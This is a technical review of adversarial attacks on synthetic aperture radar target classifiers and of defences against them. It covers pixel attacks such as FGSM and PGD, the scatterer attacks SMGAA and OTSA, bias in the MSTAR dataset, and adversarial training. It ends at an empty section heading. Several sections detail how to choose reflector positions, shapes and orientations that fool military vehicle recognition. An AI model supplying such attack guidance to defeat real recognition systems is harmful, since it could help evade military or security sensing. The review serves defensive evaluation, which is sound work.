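# Adversarial attacks on radar target classifiers, and preprocessing and detection defences

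## How a radar classifier works and what an attacker can change

A radar target classifier is a program that identifies an object from its radar echo. It may tell a tank from a bulldozer, an oil tanker from a cargo ship, or a person walking from a person crawling. Engineers call the task automatic target recognition (ATR). Most research on it uses synthetic aperture radar (SAR), in which a radar on an aircraft or satellite combines the echoes it gathers along its path into one high-resolution image. SAR works at night and through cloud, but its images are hard for people to read, so operators who have many of them depend on software. Over the past decade, most of that software has come to use deep neural networks.

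An attacker can make a neural network output the wrong class by altering its input, often with a change too small for a person to notice. Radar classifiers are also vulnerable, but a radar image is produced through many processing steps, and an outsider can interfere with only some of them.

### From pulse to label

Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, a study of attacks with metal reflectors, write out the chain for spotlight mode, where the antenna keeps pointing at one patch of ground while the platform flies past. The radar transmits a train of identical pulses. Each is a chirp, a tone whose frequency climbs steadily:

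$$E(t) = A\,\mathrm{rect}(t/T)\,\cos(2\pi f_0 t + \pi K t^2)$$

Here $A$ is the amplitude, $T$ the pulse length, $f_0$ the centre frequency and $K$ the rate at which the frequency rises; the rect function switches the pulse on and off. An outside attacker cannot change any of these but may know the radar's specifications, as *SAIPAS* assumes.

An attacker can change the echo that reaches the radar. A reflection from distance $r$ arrives after a delay of $2r/c$, where $c$ is the speed of light, and the reflections from everything in the beam add together. Anyone with access to the ground can put up a metal object or cover the vehicle with something that returns less energy. They can also transmit a signal that the receiver picks up along with the real echoes. In *A Survey of Adversarial Attacks on SAR Target Recognition*, Ruan, Cui and Mao (2024) propose both changing the target's backscatter,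 the energy it returns towards the radar, and emitting interference with finely controlled amplitude and phase.

The receiver then strips off the carrier frequency and samples the remaining signal, producing a table of complex numbers with time within a pulse along one axis and platform position along the other. In *SAR Image Formation*, Xu and Sandwell describe how to focus this table in a few steps. The processor compresses each echo in range by deconvolving the known chirp, corrects for the change in distance as the platform moves, and then compresses along the flight path in much the same way. Range resolution is $c/2B$ for a bandwidth $B$, so one-foot detail takes roughly 500 MHz. Collecting echoes over a longer stretch of the flight path gives finer detail in that direction.

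An outside attacker cannot change the focusing software but can rely on it being linear, so the image of a scene with extra reflectors is approximately the image of the scene plus the image of the reflectors. Lemeire and colleagues base their attack on this sum, which also lets researchers add simulated reflectors to real recordings without flying a radar. The sum applies to the complex image, whose pixels have the form $I + jQ$. Most classifiers use only the magnitude $\sqrt{I^2+Q^2}$, which discards the phase. Magnitudes do not simply add, because two scatterers in the same pixel can reinforce or cancel each other.

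A full SAR image covers far more ground than any target. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, trace the standard answer to a system that Lincoln Laboratory proposed in 1993: a quick prescreening of the whole image, a closer look at the candidates, and only then classification. The usual prescreener is a constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detector, which El-Darymli, McGuire and colleagues (2018), in *Target detection in synthetic aperture radar imagery*, describe in detail. For each pixel under test, the detector averages the power of $N$ pixels in a ring around it, with a gap between so that the target itself stays out of the average. It reports a detection when the pixel exceeds $\alpha$ times that average. In the simplest version

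$$\alpha = N\left(P_{FA}^{-1/N} - 1\right)$$

where $P_{FA}$ is the false-alarm probability the designer will accept. With a ring of 56 pixels and one false alarm in 10,000, $\alpha$ comes to about 10. The threshold follows the surroundings, and so an outsider can move it: the method assumes that no second bright object stands in the ring.

The system cuts out a chip, a small image that often measures 128 by 128 pixels, around each detection. Before classification, it rescales the chip's pixel values. Methods for this step, called normalisation, vary considerably. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, stretches the contrast of each chip between its 1st and 99th percentiles. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, use a dataset's official conversion tool, which maps amplitude linearly onto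 the range 0 to 255 and then enhances the contrast. If the scale depends on the chip's own brightest values, adding one bright object can change every other pixel too.

The last stage is the network, which turns the chip into one score per class and assigns the label with the highest score. A-ConvNet, a small convolutional network made for SAR and often targeted in attack papers, has about 0.3 million parameters. To alter the network's weights or input values, an attacker needs access to the inside of the system or an interface that accepts images.

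### Why a tank is a handful of bright points

A SAR chip of a tank shows a few bright spots and short lines with a dark patch behind them, rather than the outline and surfaces visible in a photograph. At wavelengths of about three centimetres, used by the X-band radars common in this field, smooth armour acts like a mirror and reflects most of the energy away from the radar. Places where plates meet at right angles reflect it straight back. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2022) uses the standard approximation that, at high frequencies, the total backscatter is the sum of the responses of separate scatterers. The attributed scattering centre model describes each scatterer by a few numbers, such as amplitude, position and length.

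The dark patch is a radar shadow, which forms because the vehicle blocks the radar from reaching the ground behind it. Training slides from ESA (2021) explain the same effect for terrain, where steep slopes facing away from the radar return no signal. The shadow's shape carries information. In an earlier experiment that Shaya summarises, Heiligers and Huizing gave a network only the shadows, and it still classified 77.0% of the vehicles correctly. Much of the vehicle is missing from the image because only the side facing the radar returns much energy. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) notes that this makes even centring a vehicle in its chip non-trivial.

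A target's radar signature depends on the aspect angle, the direction in azimuth and incidence from which the radar views it. A right-angled corner that faces the radar on one pass may be hidden behind the turret on the next. A flat side gives a strong return when the radar views it square on and a weak one a few degrees away. According to Zhou and colleagues, even relatively small changes of angle may change which scattering centres dominate. Shaya measured the effect on classification accuracy using ATRNet-STAR, a recent dataset of 40 civilian vehicle types. With the amount of training data fixed, mean accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away in depression (the angle below the horizontal), 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Guessing would give 2.5%. Changes of angle also make attacks harder, because a reflector that works from one direction may do nothing from another, and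 the attacker seldom knows where the radar will be.

The rest of the chip is clutter, meaning echoes from grass, trees, buildings and other surroundings. Both clutter and target are covered in speckle, a grainy pattern that is inherent to coherent imaging and that a better receiver would not remove. One resolution cell of a meadow contains many stalks and stones, whose echoes arrive with unrelated phases, so they add up in some cells and cancel in others. In the simplest model in El-Darymli and colleagues, $I$ and $Q$ are Gaussian, and the power of a pixel therefore follows an exponential distribution. About 5% of the pixels in a uniform field are then more than three times as bright as the average. Real terrain requires distributions with more parameters. Speckle helps an attacker because a stray bright pixel doesn't stand out, but it also makes the attack harder because noise or a smoothing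 filter can wipe out a very faint alteration.

Range profiles and micro-Doppler spectrograms are also common inputs. A range profile plots echo strength against distance along the line of sight. It is quick to obtain because it needs no synthetic aperture, but it has only one dimension, so scatterers at the same distance, such as a turret and a track, fall into one cell. A micro-Doppler spectrogram plots frequency shift against time. Swinging arms, legs and rotor blades move relative to the body and leave periodic traces, which a network can use to identify activities such as walking or falling.

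### Changing pixels and changing the scene

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose so that a classifier gets it wrong. Write $x$ for the chip, $y$ for its true class, $f$ for the network and $\mathcal{L}$ for the loss, a number that grows as the network's output moves away from the right answer. Training adjusts the network's weights to make the loss small. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the chip to make the loss large:

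$$\max_{\delta}\ \mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta),\,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon$$

The attacker adds a perturbation $\delta$ to the image, and the budget $\epsilon$ limits its size in the $\ell_p$ norm. For $p = \infty$, the budget limits the largest change to any single pixel; for $p = 2$, the overall energy of the change; and for $p = 0$, the number of pixels the attacker can change.

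The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) solves this crudely in one move. The attacker runs the chip through the network and computes the loss. He then works backwards to the gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, which tells him for every pixel whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. He ignores the size of each entry, keeps the sign, and shifts every pixel by the full budget in the harmful direction:

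$$x_{adv} = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(x),y))$$

Changes this small can matter because their effects add up across the image. A 128 by 128 chip has 16,384 pixels. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1, the budget allows a change of 0.01 per pixel, and the gradient has an average absolute size of 0.02 per pixel. To a first approximation, the loss then rises by 16,384 × 0.01 × 0.02, or about 3.3. With the usual cross-entropy loss, that cuts the probability of the correct class from nearly 100% to about 4%.

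Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the move with smaller steps. It starts at the original chip or at a random point within the budget and takes a short step along the sign of the gradient. If any pixel has now strayed more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, PGD sets it back to the limit. It then computes a fresh gradient at the new point and goes round again, often for tens of rounds. The network's response curves, so a gradient taken at the start goes stale, and PGD usually finds stronger perturbations than FGSM for the same budget. (The name says descent although the attacker climbs; he descends on the negative of the loss.)

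Both methods produce a list of changes to pixels that exist only after focusing, detection, cropping and rescaling. To apply the changes, the attacker must alter the victim's data between those steps and the network, or send finished images to an online classifier. An intruder who can alter the victim's data might well have simpler options than adjusting pixels. The list also doesn't tell the attacker what to build on the ground to produce the same changes. Peng and colleagues show that a real scatterer leaves a spread-out response with side lobes, unlike the fine pattern that FGSM adds across a whole chip. Keeping the pixel changes small does not bring that pattern closer to what a radar could record.

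An attack through the scene has the same objective, but the attacker searches over physical variables such as the position and orientation of a reflector. The attacker computes what each choice would add to the image and keeps the one that raises the classifier's loss most. The perturbation then passes through every stage of the victim's radar processing, so the attacker needs no access to the victim's computers.

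Every success rate for a "physical" attack on SAR recognition so far comes from simulation. Ruan and colleagues call much of the existing work pseudo-physical, because researchers applied scattering models to finished images without passing the result through the imaging process. Lemeire and colleagues, who do model that process, say they know of no validated attack with a real radar in flight.

### What the attacker knows, and how to score him

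FGSM and PGD are white-box attacks when they compute the gradient from the victim's own network. Attackers often don't have that network, but they can train a substitute and compute the attack on it, hoping that it will also fool the victim. This is called a transfer attack. Peng and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which adversarial examples transferred well between quite different SAR classifiers.

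Besides knowledge of the network, a real-world attacker would also want to know the radar's frequency, bandwidth and imaging mode, and its aspect angle at the moment of measurement. *SAIPAS* assumes that the attacker knows the network and the radar's specifications but not the angle. According to Lemeire and colleagues, all earlier physical attacks on SAR assumed that the angle was known too.

An attacker who knows about the defence can mount an adaptive attack, which is designed and optimised to defeat it. Suppose a classifier has a smoothing filter in front of it. A white-box attacker who computes the gradient on the network alone will produce fine patterns that the filter removes, which makes the defence look excellent. An attacker who includes the filter in the computation searches only among patterns that survive it. Both have full access to the network's weights, so the label "white-box"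 does not show whether an attack took the defence into account. For nearly every defence in this literature, the first thing to check is whether it was tested against an adaptive attack.

Results come in two currencies that are easy to confuse. The fooling rate is the share of originally correct classifications that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs that the classifier still gets right. Suppose an evaluator attacks 1,000 chips on each of two invented classifiers, and that chips which were wrong before the attack stay wrong:

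| Classifier | Correct before the attack | New errors under attack | Fooling rate | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, no defence | 950 | 570 | 60% | 38% |
| B, heavy filtering | 600 | 240 | 40% | 36% |

The filter cuts the fooling rate by a third, but it also lowers accuracy on clean images by 35 points, and robust accuracy falls slightly. Under the assumption above, robust accuracy equals clean accuracy times one minus the fooling rate, so a fooling rate means little unless clean accuracy is reported with it. If the evaluator attacks only the chips that were classified correctly before the attack, robust accuracy and the fooling rate add up to 100%, and neither figure reflects the loss of clean accuracy.

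### MSTAR

Most of the numbers on attacks and defences for ground vehicles come from one dataset, MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition). It came out of a programme that the US defence research agency DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory ran in the 1990s. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) lists the ten public classes: four armoured personnel carriers, two tanks, a rocket launcher, an air defence unit, a truck and a bulldozer. An airborne X-band radar recorded the vehicles in spotlight mode, at one-foot resolution and from every compass direction.

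In the standard test, networks are trained on chips taken at a depression angle of 17° and tested on chips taken at 15°. Good networks reach about 99% accuracy. Papers don't all use the same set of chips, so small differences in accuracy between them are best ignored. Shaya uses 3,671 chips for training and 3,203 for testing, while the class counts in *SAIPAS* add up to 2,747 and 2,425 at the same two angles, probably because some authors include several variants of a vehicle and others include only one.

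In MSTAR, all chips of a class show the same physical scene from different angles. Lemeire and colleagues chose the dataset partly because this lets them fix a set of reflectors around a vehicle and test the arrangement from every recorded direction. The same property makes MSTAR a poor test of recognition, because if the T-72 always stands on its own patch of grass, a classifier can identify the class from the grass. *Learning Invariant Representation via Contrastive Feature Alignment* (2023) describes this link between target and clutter as a bias of the collection, and researchers had warned about it as early as 2004.

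Shaya measured how well a modern network can classify vehicles from the background alone. He set the central 96 by 96 pixels of every chip to zero, which removed the vehicle and left a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames named the missing vehicle correctly 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. This proves that the background is sufficient for a good score, but it does not show how much a network trained on whole chips uses the background, especially since the central 64 by 64 pixels around the vehicle give 98.5% on their own.

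Two other experiments test more directly how much classifiers rely on clutter. In a study that Shaya reports, Belloni and colleagues took a trained classifier with 98% accuracy and removed the clutter from its input. Accuracy fell to 33%, nearly as low as when they masked the target (27%), though some of the drop may have occurred because the network had not been trained on masked images. Li and colleagues computed Shapley values, which credit each region of the chip with its average contribution over all combinations of regions. Across eight networks, clutter received between 27% and 50% of the credit. One cause was that the ratio of target brightness to clutter brightness differs by class and is similar in the training and test sets. When the team randomised that ratio, clutter's share fell, but the larger networks still used the texture of the ground.

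Classifiers trained on newer data still rely on the background. On the ordinary split of ATRNet-STAR, which covers five scenes, Shaya got 63.3% accuracy with the vehicle removed. On the split that trains in simple scenes and tests in cluttered ones, accuracy was 22.8% on whole chips and 30.8% on chips showing only the vehicle, so the background lowered accuracy there.

A network trained on MSTAR may use background clutter to identify a vehicle's class, which can also affect attack results. A reflector on the ground beside the vehicle adds a false scatterer, but it also covers or outshines some of that clutter. Part of a high fooling rate could come from this loss of clutter, and that part would be weak evidence of how the attack would perform against a classifier trained on varied backgrounds. Repeating the attack on a network trained with the background masked out would show how large that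 part is.

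## Artificial scatterers computed from a scattering model

To mislead a radar classifier by adding an object to the scene, an attacker must first predict how the object will appear in the image. Radar engineers had formulas for this by the 1990s and used them to describe the bright points of real vehicles. According to Peng and colleagues, Dang and colleagues used such a formula in a 2021 attack that fooled a simple two-class classifier 42% of the time. A year later, Peng's group extended the idea to deep networks with the Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Attack (SMGAA), which computes the image of up to three false scatterers, adds it to a chip, and adjusts the scatterers until the network misclassifies the vehicle.

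### The echo of a single scatterer

SMGAA uses the attributed scattering centre model. For one scatterer, the model gives the echo as a function of the radar frequency $f$ and the azimuth $\phi$, measured from the middle of the stretch of flight path that forms the image:

$$E(f,\phi) = A\left(j\frac{f}{f_c}\right)^{\alpha} \exp\left(-j\frac{4\pi f}{c}(x\cos\phi + y\sin\phi)\right)\,\mathrm{sinc}\left(\frac{2\pi f}{c}L\sin(\phi-\bar\phi)\right)\exp(-2\pi f\gamma\sin\phi)$$

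Here $f_c$ is the radar's centre frequency, $c$ the speed of light and $j$ the imaginary unit. The other seven symbols describe the scatterer, and SMGAA searches over them within fixed limits:

| Symbol | Meaning | Range in SMGAA |
|---|---|---|
| $A$ | Amplitude | 0 to 10, with a cap on the resulting brightness |
| $x$, $y$ | Position in range and along the flight path | Anywhere in the chip |
| $\alpha$ | Change of the echo with frequency | −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 |
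| $L$ | Length | 0 to 5 pixels, about a metre |
| $\bar\phi$ | Orientation | Within 1.5° of the middle of the arc |
| $\gamma$ | Change of the echo with angle, for compact scatterers | 0 to 2 after rescaling |

The first exponential places the scatterer in the image. The term $x\cos\phi + y\sin\phi$ is the scatterer's distance relative to the centre of the scene, and the wave covers that distance twice, so the factor is $4\pi$ instead of $2\pi$.

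The sinc factor ($\sin u / u$) applies to long objects such as edges and cylinders. It equals 1 when the object lies square to the radar and falls quickly as the object turns away. At 9.6 GHz, the echo of a one-metre edge reaches zero only 0.9° from that position. A compact scatterer has $L = 0$, so the factor stays at 1 and the echo changes only slowly with angle, through $\gamma$.

The exponent $\alpha$ depends on the object's shape. It is 1 for a trihedral (three plates meeting at right angles) and for a dihedral (two plates), 0.5 for a cylinder and 0 for a sphere. For diffraction, it is −0.5 at an edge and −1 at a corner.

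In practice, $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ hardly matter. The MSTAR radar covered 0.59 GHz around 9.6 GHz, so $f/f_c$ stays within about 3% of 1, and raising it to any power between −1 and 1 still gives a value close to 1. When Peng and colleagues changed $\alpha$ to every other value in finished scatterers, the fooling rate stayed the same, and varying $\gamma$ made no difference either. They conclude that an attacker would not have to engineer special materials. The attack depends on the scatterers' amplitude, position, length and orientation.

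### From the echo to the chip

SMGAA turns the formula into pixels by imitating the radar's processing. It evaluates the echo at 85 frequencies across the band and at 85 angles across an arc of 2.9°. It moves these samples from a polar to a rectangular grid, multiplies them by a window that weakens the side lobes, pads the grid with zeros to 128 by 128, and applies an inverse Fourier transform. The magnitude of the result is an image whose pixels measure roughly 17 by 20 cm. One scatterer appears as a blurred spot or a short line, with 99% of its energy in about 50 of the 7,744 pixels of an 88 by 88 chip.

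SMGAA adds this image to the chip pixel by pixel. Peng and colleagues justify the addition by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but both images here are magnitudes, so the sum is exact only if the scatterer's echo arrives in phase with whatever the pixel already contains. If a pixel on the vehicle has a value of 0.5 and the scatterer contributes another 0.5, SMGAA gives 1.0, but the true value could be anything from 0 to 1.0. Moving the object 8 mm along the line of sight changes the round trip by half a wavelength, which would be enough to go from one extreme to the other. The error is small in the dark parts of a chip, where there is little for the scatterer to interfere with.

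### The search for damaging scatterers

Write $F$ for the network, $\theta_i$ for the seven numbers of scatterer $i$, and $I$ for the computed image. The attacker solves

$$\max_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N}\ \mathcal{L}\big(F(x + I(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)),\,y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta_{\min} \le \theta_i \le \theta_{\max}$$

Every step from the seven numbers to the loss is differentiable, so the attacker can backpropagate through the network and the Fourier transform. The gradient shows, for instance, whether shifting a scatterer slightly towards the radar would raise the loss.

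Following the gradient uphill isn't enough, because the search easily gets stuck. A scatterer on one side of the turret may have to cross a stretch where the loss drops before it reaches a better place. SMGAA deals with this mostly by adding chance:

1. It creates 100 candidate arrangements. Each scatterer gets a random type and a random position on the vehicle or in its shadow, which SMGAA takes from a published pixel map of MSTAR.
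2. It moves every parameter in the direction of the gradient's sign, by a step of random size. Parameters that define the type, such as $\alpha$, stay fixed.
3. It keeps the move if the loss went up. If the loss went down, it still keeps the move half the time.
4. After a successful move, it shifts the average step size halfway towards the step that worked.

The 100 candidates run independently and in parallel for up to 90 rounds. The search ends early if one lowers the network's confidence in the true class below 10%.

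During the search, SMGAA keeps each scatterer's response at or below that of the target's brightest pixel. Without that cap, a very bright scatterer would dim the whole vehicle when the system rescales the chip, and this dimming is a separate way to attack a classifier.

### How often SMGAA works

Peng and colleagues trained eight networks on MSTAR, with clean accuracies between 96.3% and 98.1%. They attacked 1,000 test chips that all eight networks had classified correctly, 100 from each class. The table gives the fooling rates in percent.

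| Network | 1 scatterer | 2 scatterers | 3 scatterers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 67.3 | 87.4 | 93.0 |
| VGG11 | 49.5 | 78.8 | 89.8 |
| ResNet50 | 50.2 | 73.2 | 85.3 |
| DenseNet121 | 43.8 | 69.0 | 81.7 |
| MobileNetV2 | 39.5 | 62.8 | 74.8 |
| AConvNet | 60.4 | 82.4 | 91.9 |
| ShuffleNetV2 | 59.2 | 79.4 | 88.8 |
| SqueezeNet | 59.6 | 83.9 | 92.3 |
| Average | 53.7 | 77.1 | 87.2 |

These are white-box results. When Peng and colleagues computed three scatterers on one network and tested them on another, the average fooling rate dropped from 87.2% to 25.7%. VGG11 was the best substitute network, with a fooling rate of 33.0%.

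With three scatterers, the attacker chooses only 21 numbers, while a pixel attack can set thousands, but this restriction weakens the attack surprisingly little. At the same overall energy, a pixel attack called the speckle-variant attack had an average fooling rate of 85.6%, slightly lower than SMGAA's, although it transferred better, at 38.3%. SMGAA also beat PGD (87.2% to 53.8%), but I would give that comparison little weight because PGD could change each pixel by only about 1.4 grey levels out of 255, whereas a scatterer concentrates its energy in a few bright pixels.

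Peng and colleagues also ran a smaller search on 100 chips, with one scatterer, to find out which positions and shapes fool the networks most often. Scatterers that started on the vehicle or in its shadow fooled the eight networks 45.6% of the time on average, compared with 34.0% for those that started anywhere in the chip and 20.9% for those that started on the surrounding ground. The low figure for the ground makes it unlikely that much of the attack's success comes from disturbing the ground, which networks trained on MSTAR can use to tell classes apart. However, a single scatterer affects only a small part of the ground. The most sensitive places were the shadowed areas and the sides of the vehicle.

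Shape mattered even more. Long scatterers (dihedrals, cylinders and edges) reached 57.5%, and compact ones such as trihedrals and spheres 22.4%. Long scatterers alter more pixels but, unlike compact ones, their echo vanishes when the viewing angle changes by about a degree.

SMGAA pushes the network away from the correct class without choosing which wrong class replaces it, and the errors for each vehicle fall into two to five other classes. Earlier attacks on MSTAR had shown the same pattern. Most altered images of the D7 bulldozer were classified as a truck, an air defence unit or a T-62 tank, whatever the network or attack method.

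### Keeping the scatterers on the vehicle

Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023), in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, object to placing scatterers in the vehicle's shadow. Their On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA) uses the same formula and parameter limits as this method but requires every scatterer to be on the vehicle.

Their main reason is that an object in the radar shadow reflects almost no signal back. The shadow also moves as the radar's direction changes, so a spot in shadow on one pass may be outside it on the next. Finally, an object fixed to the vehicle travels with it, which matters if the target is to move.

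OTSA enforces the rule with a positioning score. Let $M$ be the set of pixels that belong to the vehicle, again taken from the published pixel map. A scatterer at $(x,y)$ scores

$$S(x,y) = \min\left(\sum_{(x',y')\in M}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2+(y-y')^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),\ S_{\max}\right)$$

and the attacker maximises the loss plus the average score:

$$\mathcal{L}\big(F(x + I(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)),\,y\big) + \frac{\lambda}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} S(x_i,y_i)$$

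Ye and colleagues set $\sigma = 0.4$ pixels, $S_{\max} = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 10$. On the vehicle, the sum exceeds 0.5, so the score is flat and only the classifier's loss affects the scatterer's position. The sum falls to about 0.5 half a pixel beyond a straight edge of the vehicle, and to about 0.05 one pixel beyond it. Moving a single scatterer one pixel off the vehicle therefore lowers the objective by about 4.5 points. Reducing the network's confidence in the true class from 100% to 10% raises it by only 2.3, which doesn't offset that loss.

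With three scatterers, each one's share of the score is a third as large, so moving one off the vehicle could be advantageous. The stopping rule keeps such a result from counting as a success, because it requires all scatterers to be on the vehicle and the confidence to be below a low level such as 10%. The score also draws scatterers back to the vehicle only over a very short range. It falls to about four millionths two pixels out, so the method relies on starting every scatterer on the vehicle and moving it in small steps.

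### What the constraint costs

Ye and colleagues attacked nine classifiers, eight convolutional and one graph network, with 100 chips that all nine had classified correctly. They report significantly higher success than SMGAA, but they got this result by deleting SMGAA's off-target scatterers before scoring it. An attack designed around three scatterers will do badly if it loses two of them. The comparison shows that SMGAA often places scatterers off the vehicle when their positions are unconstrained, but not how much success an attacker loses by keeping them all on the vehicle.

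A better estimate comes from a follow-up by much the same team. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, list the accuracy of three networks under OTSA, and two of these, AConvNet and AlexNet, also appear in the SMGAA experiments. AConvNet fell from 97.3% to 47.7%, 15.5% and 8.0% with one, two and three scatterers. AlexNet fell from 97.1% to 41.7%, 22.2% and 17.1%. If chips that were wrong before the attack stayed wrong, these accuracies convert into the following fooling rates:

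| Network | Scatterers | SMGAA | OTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| AConvNet | 1 | 60.4% | 51.0% |
| AConvNet | 2 | 82.4% | 84.1% |
| AConvNet | 3 | 91.9% | 91.8% |
| AlexNet | 1 | 67.3% | 57.1% |
| AlexNet | 2 | 87.4% | 77.1% |
| AlexNet | 3 | 93.0% | 82.4% |

On these figures, keeping the scatterers on the vehicle lowers the attack's success rate by about ten points on AlexNet. On AConvNet, it lowers the rate by about nine points with one scatterer and not at all with two or three. The comparison is rough, because the networks in the 2024 paper are Bayesian versions that draw their weights at random, and the two teams used different sets of chips. Still, a large drop would have shown up, so the attack does not need to place scatterers in the shadow.

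### From seven numbers to an object

Peng and colleagues used the shadow because, together with the vehicle, it carries most of the structural information in a chip, so a false scatterer there is more likely to deceive the network. The objection remains that nothing lying in the shadow would reflect.

The objection does not hold for a reflector mounted high enough. At MSTAR's test angle of 15°, a vehicle 2.4 m high casts a shadow about 9 m long. Halfway along the shadow, the beam passes 1.2 m above the ground, so a reflector on a taller pole would be lit and could produce a bright spot in the shadow. But the scattering model in both attacks is two-dimensional, with no height parameter, so an attacker following SMGAA's output would not know to use a pole. Ye and colleagues name a three-dimensional scattering model as future work.

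OTSA removes the problem with shadow but makes the error from adding magnitudes worse, because the vehicle is the brightest part of the chip. An object bolted to the armour would also hide whatever is behind it and create new reflections between itself and the armour, and the formula covers neither effect. The amplitude $A$ does not translate directly into a size, because its unit is the brightness of the rescaled chip. The attacker would have to work out how strongly the vehicle itself reflects before making the object.

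Orientation is a harder requirement to meet. Both attacks confine $\bar\phi$ to within 1.5° of the middle of the arc, so a long scatterer has to face the radar almost exactly. Long scatterers also fool the networks most often. An attacker would have to know the radar's azimuth to within a degree or two, or use compact shapes, which worked less than half as often in the SMGAA tests. Lemeire and colleagues avoid this requirement by modelling reflectors over many directions.

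Both attacks also compute a new arrangement for every chip. In the field, the attacker has to place his objects before the radar takes the image, so he cannot use that image to compute the arrangement. He could use a simulated image instead. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024) tests how well simulated images work for this, using PGD on pixels. Perturbations computed from measured images on one substitute network fooled ten other networks 51.9% of the time on average. When the substitute was trained on simulated images and the perturbations were computed from simulated images, the rate fell to 25.0%. Tuning the substitute for the task raised it to 47.4%. Simulated images may therefore be good enough for an attacker who tunes his substitute, though the test assumed that he could apply the perturbation exactly to each pixel.

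Peng and colleagues offer some evidence that the attack tolerates small errors. They shifted the parameters of finished scatterers and attacked AConvNet again. The fooling rate held up within a fairly narrow band of shifts and declined outside it. Scatterers failed when they were too bright as well as when they were too dim, and errors in range reduced the fooling rate more than errors along the flight path. This is a useful test of how precise an attacker would have to be, but it relies on the same scattering model, so it can't reveal effects that the model leaves out. Peng and colleagues leave real-world validation to future work.

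SMGAA and OTSA therefore do not fully describe an attack that someone could build. Restricting the attacker to false scatterers is still meaningful, because these are closer to something a radar could record than PGD's fine patterns are, and they are harder to remove by filtering the image.

### Training on false scatterers

Peng and colleagues designed SMGAA for defence as well as attack. Their remedy is adversarial training: during training, they add the most damaging scatterers they can find to each chip and teach the network to give the right answer anyway. In symbols, training looks for weights $w$ that solve

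$$\min_w\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N}\mathcal{L}\big(F_w(x + I(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The full search would be far too slow to repeat for every chip in every round of training. They therefore used a cheap version, with three scatterers, one candidate instead of 100, and 20 rounds. For comparison, they trained a second AConvNet on PGD examples with a budget of 4/255. The table shows accuracy in percent:

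| Attack at test time | Ordinary training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| 1 scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| 2 scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| 3 scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training the network on chips with artificial scatterers roughly doubled its accuracy against one scatterer and raised it almost sixfold against three, while lowering accuracy on clean chips by 0.7 points. The network still misclassified more than half of the chips with three scatterers, but its average confidence in the wrong class fell from 91.0% to 80.7%.

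Each kind of training failed against the other attack. The PGD-trained network did no better than an ordinary one against a single scatterer and barely better against three. Training on scatterers reduced accuracy under PGD from 41.9% to 13.4%. This may be because training on scatterers teaches the network to disregard a few bright spots and rely more on faint detail spread over the chip, which PGD alters. Peng and colleagues don't test this explanation or report results for a network trained on both kinds of example.

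A white-box attack on an adversarially trained network is adaptive if it uses that network's gradients, because the defence is in the weights. Peng and colleagues do not say explicitly that they recomputed the attacks on each trained network, but their results suggest that they did. In their transfer tests, which used a smaller budget, PGD examples computed on one network fooled others only about 1% of the time, so examples computed on a different network are unlikely to have cut accuracy to 13.4%.

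The test attack was also stronger than the one used in training, which makes the result stronger evidence for the defence. But both attacks used the same formula, the same limits on length and brightness, and no more than three scatterers. An attacker who knew about the training could try a fourth scatterer, or one brighter than the cap allows, and the table has no results for either.

More recent work has concentrated on pixel attacks. In *ARMOR*, Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained networks on PGD examples with a budget of 8/255, then shrank them to run on small programmable chips. Their AlexNet became 18.3 times smaller, while its accuracy on MSTAR under PGD fell only from 75.4% to 73.1%. The team measured robustness only against PGD, although two of its members had worked on OTSA. Given how the PGD-trained AConvNet fared in the earlier experiment, these results are not evidence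 that the networks would withstand artificial scatterers.

### Later use of the two attacks

SMGAA and OTSA date from 2022 and 2023, and other researchers have since varied the method. *SAR-AE-SFP* (2024) cites two more attacks built on scattering centres. In their review, Lemeire and colleagues describe a move from abstract scatterers to specific objects. These are mostly corner reflectors, but also include reflective stickers and metasurfaces, which are thin panels whose reflection an attacker can switch electronically. The reviewers add that a physics-based formula makes it easier to develop a physical attack but does not guarantee that one exists.

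OTSA has stayed in use longest as a test for defences. In 2026, *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* still used it as its radar-specific attack, alongside general ones such as PGD. Testing against both is better than testing against PGD alone, because protection against one has not carried over to the other. The OTSA test is adaptive only if the search over the seven numbers includes the defence.

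## Corner reflectors that fool a classifier from unknown viewing angles

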